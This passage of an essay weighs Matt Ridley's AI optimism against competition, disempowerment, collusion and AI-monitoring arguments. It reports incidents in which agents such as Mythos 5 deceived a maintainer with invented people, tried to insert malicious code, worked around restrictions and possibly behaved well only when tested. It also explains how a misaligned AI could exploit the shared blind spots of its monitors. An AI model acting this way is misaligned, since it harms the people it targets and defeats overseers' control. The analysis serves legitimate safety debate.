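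If there is an anthropic shadow, the evidence is weaker still. If half of all such catastrophes would have left nobody able to study the past, the two-to-one advantage would shrink to about three to two. If all of them would have, the advantage would disappear. By Thomas's reasoning, it stays at two to one. Nuclear war would probably leave witnesses in any case. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments people live in, to end the species. The dispute over the anthropic shadow therefore matters less here than the shortness of the record. The record provides even less evidence about AI, because there were no capable AI agents for most of those eighty years.

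### Counterfactuals and causes

The obvious weakness in Salisbury's argument is that nobody can observe histories that did not happen, and he concedes that judging them is an "immensely difficult task". He replies that asking whether humanity is heading in the right direction is asking about the future, which requires considering several possible outcomes anyway, and that a narrow escape in the past is relevant to the chance of escaping again.

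Pinker takes this difficulty further in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that because we "cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes", a stated probability for a rare disaster mostly expresses the assessor's own confidence. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, which addresses Pinker and not Ridley, replies that he still accepts that very bad things can happen, which is enough to justify modest spending on prevention. It also criticizes him for mentioning biases that exaggerate danger but omitting one that could hide it, observation selection, the effect behind the anthropic shadow. Thomas's paper weakens this second criticism. But Pinker's point is also a problem for optimists, because if we cannot estimate the chance of rare disasters, we cannot use rising life expectancy to show that it is small.

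Ridley does not directly answer the survivorship charge in his Munk statement, his reply to Gates or his columns on AI. His best available reply is one he gave to a different objection in Toronto, where he said that he argues from the causes of progress and not only from trends. In a 2011 talk, *Deep Optimism*, he traced humanity's success to the invention of exchange about 120,000 years ago, and said that the pace of progress depends on how many people take part. If he is right, progress was not a fluke, because people would have gone on trading and inventing even if the Munich bomb had killed Hitler, and child mortality would probably still have fallen.

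Salisbury can accept all of this, since he also thinks technology made good outcomes more likely. But the exchange of ideas, which Ridley credits with progress, produced nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, so it also helped create the risk of catastrophe.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives an example of how experience with earlier inventions can mislead. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off, but all the explosives he knew were chemical. Nielsen agrees with Ridley that people have handled the problems of technology surprisingly well, and says he would probably leave his worries to future generations if artificial superintelligence were not on the horizon. He fears that it could produce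 new dangers faster than people can learn to deal with them, and could become a threat itself.

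## Whether competition between AI systems would keep people safe

The ecosystem argument is Ridley's answer to the fear that a superintelligence could itself become a threat. He argues that many AI systems will compete for the same resources, that this competition will stop any one of them from winning, and that people can use some AIs to catch others. The main papers on competition between AI systems were published between 2023 and 2025. Ridley made his argument in 2026, so the papers address this form of reasoning and not Ridley himself.

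Ridley is probably right that there will be many AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also expects many agents that improve gradually, rather than one that becomes all-powerful overnight, although his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues in detail that competition between AIs is dangerous. Hendrycks agrees that variety offers some protection, just as farmers who plant several kinds of seed are less likely to lose a whole field to one disease.

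But having many AI agents doesn't guarantee much variety. A company can run a million copies of one model, all with the same faults. Safety depends partly on how much the systems differ in their faults.

### What ecological balance protects

Ridley is right that no virus or shark has defeated our whole species, but a virus can kill millions of people without doing that, as smallpox did for centuries until people eradicated it. Viruses that infect people also compete with each other for our bodies, which they need to reproduce, and this competition does little to protect the people they infect.

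A balance between species also does not protect any particular species. In McBride's summary of the interview, Ridley rejects the idea of one AI ruling all the others because "nothing in nature works that way". Humans are an obvious exception, as Ridley's own account of exchange implies. Hendrycks observes that tigers and gorillas are stronger than humans but now depend entirely on us for their survival.

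Ridley could answer that dominance is rare, since only one species among millions has achieved it. That would be reassuring if AI systems were like a random sample of species. But our ancestors came to dominate through intelligence and cooperation, the abilities AI companies are trying to build.

### What competition rewards

Hendrycks asks which AI systems would do best in a competition. He argues that natural selection works, even without DNA, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers base new models on old ones and copy whatever sells.

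Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first agent can, and can also break the law whenever that would be profitable and nobody would notice. It will therefore tend to earn more, and other companies will be under pressure to use agents like it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense. A system can have these traits without any malice.

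If Hendrycks is right, fiercer competition makes people less safe, the opposite of what Quantum Zeitgeist took from Ridley's speech. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, predicts "an ecosystem of competing AIs", as Ridley does, but warns that people may find it difficult to control in the long run.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that markets also punish bad behaviour. A company whose agent gets caught breaking the law may lose customers and end up in court, so trustworthy agents have an advantage too. The size of that advantage depends on whether buyers can tell a trustworthy agent from one that only appears trustworthy. Hendrycks thinks telling them apart will get harder as AI systems come to know more than the people who judge them. He gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run cleanly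 only during emissions tests.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if competition kept any AI from taking over, people could still lose control of their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI systems coordinating to seize power.

They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, largely because both depend on people. Pay for human labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Workers' spending determines much of what companies produce, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would shrink, and with them people's influence over what the economy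 produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. In that case, the competition for resources that Ridley counts on as a safeguard causes the harm.

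This also answers Ridley's 2014 question about what would be wrong with androids doing every job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can consume mainly because their work is worth paying for. Ridley could reply that people would own the androids, or that governments would share out the proceeds, as he thinks society has always shared the gains from automation. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution might keep people comfortable, but both would depend on laws made by governments that no longer needed most of their citizens.

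Their scenario is a prediction, and the evidence from earlier automation supports Ridley, because labour's share of income hardly changed while machines transformed the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, leaving people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at almost every kind of mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many jobs, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

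### Cooperation between agents

Ridley's argument requires AI systems to restrain one another, but they might instead cooperate in ways that harm people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, covers three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. One of its case studies concerns algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. In this kind of collusion, sellers' pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, so drivers pay more even though the sellers are rivals.

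AI agents have since cooperated in a more troubling way. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs involving its model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

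One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents had the same task and nothing to compete for, so the episode is not a fair test of how rivals would behave. But a company that runs thousands of agents will usually give them shared aims too, whereas nothing gives shared aims to the sharks and viruses in Ridley's argument.

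A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. It warned that it could not say how likely this behaviour was elsewhere. But in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

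METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of these dangers the same month. It tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. That is good news for now but a poor basis for long-term optimism, because the companies are working hard to remove those limits.

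Other observers see such incidents as ordinary security problems. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He concludes that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies' preoccupation with a "machine god" is making it worse. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, similarly told Claire Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that fears of machines coming alive, resenting their exploitation and wiping out humanity are "complete and absolute nonsense". He takes some risks seriously, including those to cybersecurity, and distinguishes agents from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

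Kaplan and Korman have a good case for spending more on ordinary security, since a careful reviewer stopped the malicious code in July. But Kaplan's remark rebuts a fear that Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues do not hold, since neither of their arguments requires a machine to be alive or to resent anyone. Mythos 5 was trying to finish its assigned task, and UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of its persistence. A much more capable agent with the same persistence would be a far larger security problem.

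### Using an AI to catch an AI

Ridley's other safeguard, "Use an AI to catch an AI", works best if the checking AI fails in different ways from the AI it checks. Suppose that ten AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If they miss them independently, one fault in ten billion gets past all ten. If they share a blind spot and all miss the same 10 per cent, one fault in ten gets past them, the same as with a single checker.

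Real checkers would probably fall between these extremes. The last column of the table shows the case where every checker misses the same 1 per cent of all faults and misses other faults independently. Each checker still misses 10 per cent overall.

| Number of checkers | Faults that all of them miss, with no shared blind spot | Faults that all of them miss, with a 1% shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
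| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

A second checker helps a great deal in either case, which supports Ridley. But if the checkers share even a small blind spot, the fourth through tenth add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. A misaligned AI that found the blind spot could aim for it, and would then get past the checkers much more often.

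There is some evidence that models from rival companies share faults. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Six of the seven models they compared, some made by Anthropic and some by OpenAI, often kept attacking in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

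The same result gives some support to Ridley's view. If a model can recognise harm when asked directly, a second copy acting only as a judge might stop what the first is doing. But the judge may see the first copy's excuses. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on bad evidence, that the people it targeted were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor, and cite an earlier incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

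Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company also used AI to search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No group of people could have read that many transcripts, so AI checkers are useful. But Claude was checking Claude, the arrangement most likely to leave a shared blind spot, and finding no other incidents as serious does not rule one out.

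Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December 2026 that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

AI checkers also have to do the job faithfully. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two Anthropic models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the result encouraging, but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they had detected that they were being tested.

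Hendrycks recommends something close to Ridley's slogan. He proposes a "Leviathan", a group of AIs that band together, with human help, to stop any one AI from seizing power, much as people in early societies combined against would-be tyrants. He says it may be our best defence against selfish AIs, and thinks a group with differing goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful AI. But it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members colluded against people. Hendrycks therefore wants people to remain part of the group, although he admits they may have little to offer advanced AIs in return. If so, the partnership would lack the mutual need between Ridley's fig trees and wasps.

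### Domesticated and feral AI

Some writers share Ridley's conclusion but argue for it in a way that conflicts with his reasoning. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that intelligence alone does not make a creature want to dominate. Natural selection produced that desire in animals, and AI systems are more like dogs, whose breeders removed aggressive animals from the population for thousands of years. People decide which AI models to develop and release, and customers want models that are safe and helpful. An AI selected in this way need not want to preserve itself.

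This is a serious reply to Hendrycks, because it accepts that selection shapes AI systems and disputes only who does the selecting. Its main weakness appears in a line it quotes from Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers also select for the behaviour they can see, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the newest Anthropic model in their comparison, Opus 5.5, did better than its predecessors. The essay also concedes that thousands of years of breeding have not stopped dogs from biting.

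Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* develops the same idea. Its author had already argued in a paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow while intelligent people direct the selection. But both agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. The essay discusses a newer paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises on its own in an open environment. The essayist thinks we are further from ecosystem scenarios than they suggest.

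Ridley's comparison with viruses and sharks describes an ecosystem scenario, since nobody breeds sharks or decides which viruses may spread. His reason for calm is therefore close to what these essays treat as the danger. Human Progress calls creating superintelligent Darwinian creatures "a terrible idea" and illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners reproduce. The robots become steadily deadlier even though they have many rivals.

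Ridley could remove most of the conflict by saying that he means competition between companies for customers. People would then still choose which systems survive, and rivalry between companies might well make AI safer if customers could tell which systems were safe. But this version of the argument assumes that people keep control of AI, so it cannot support the claim that they will.
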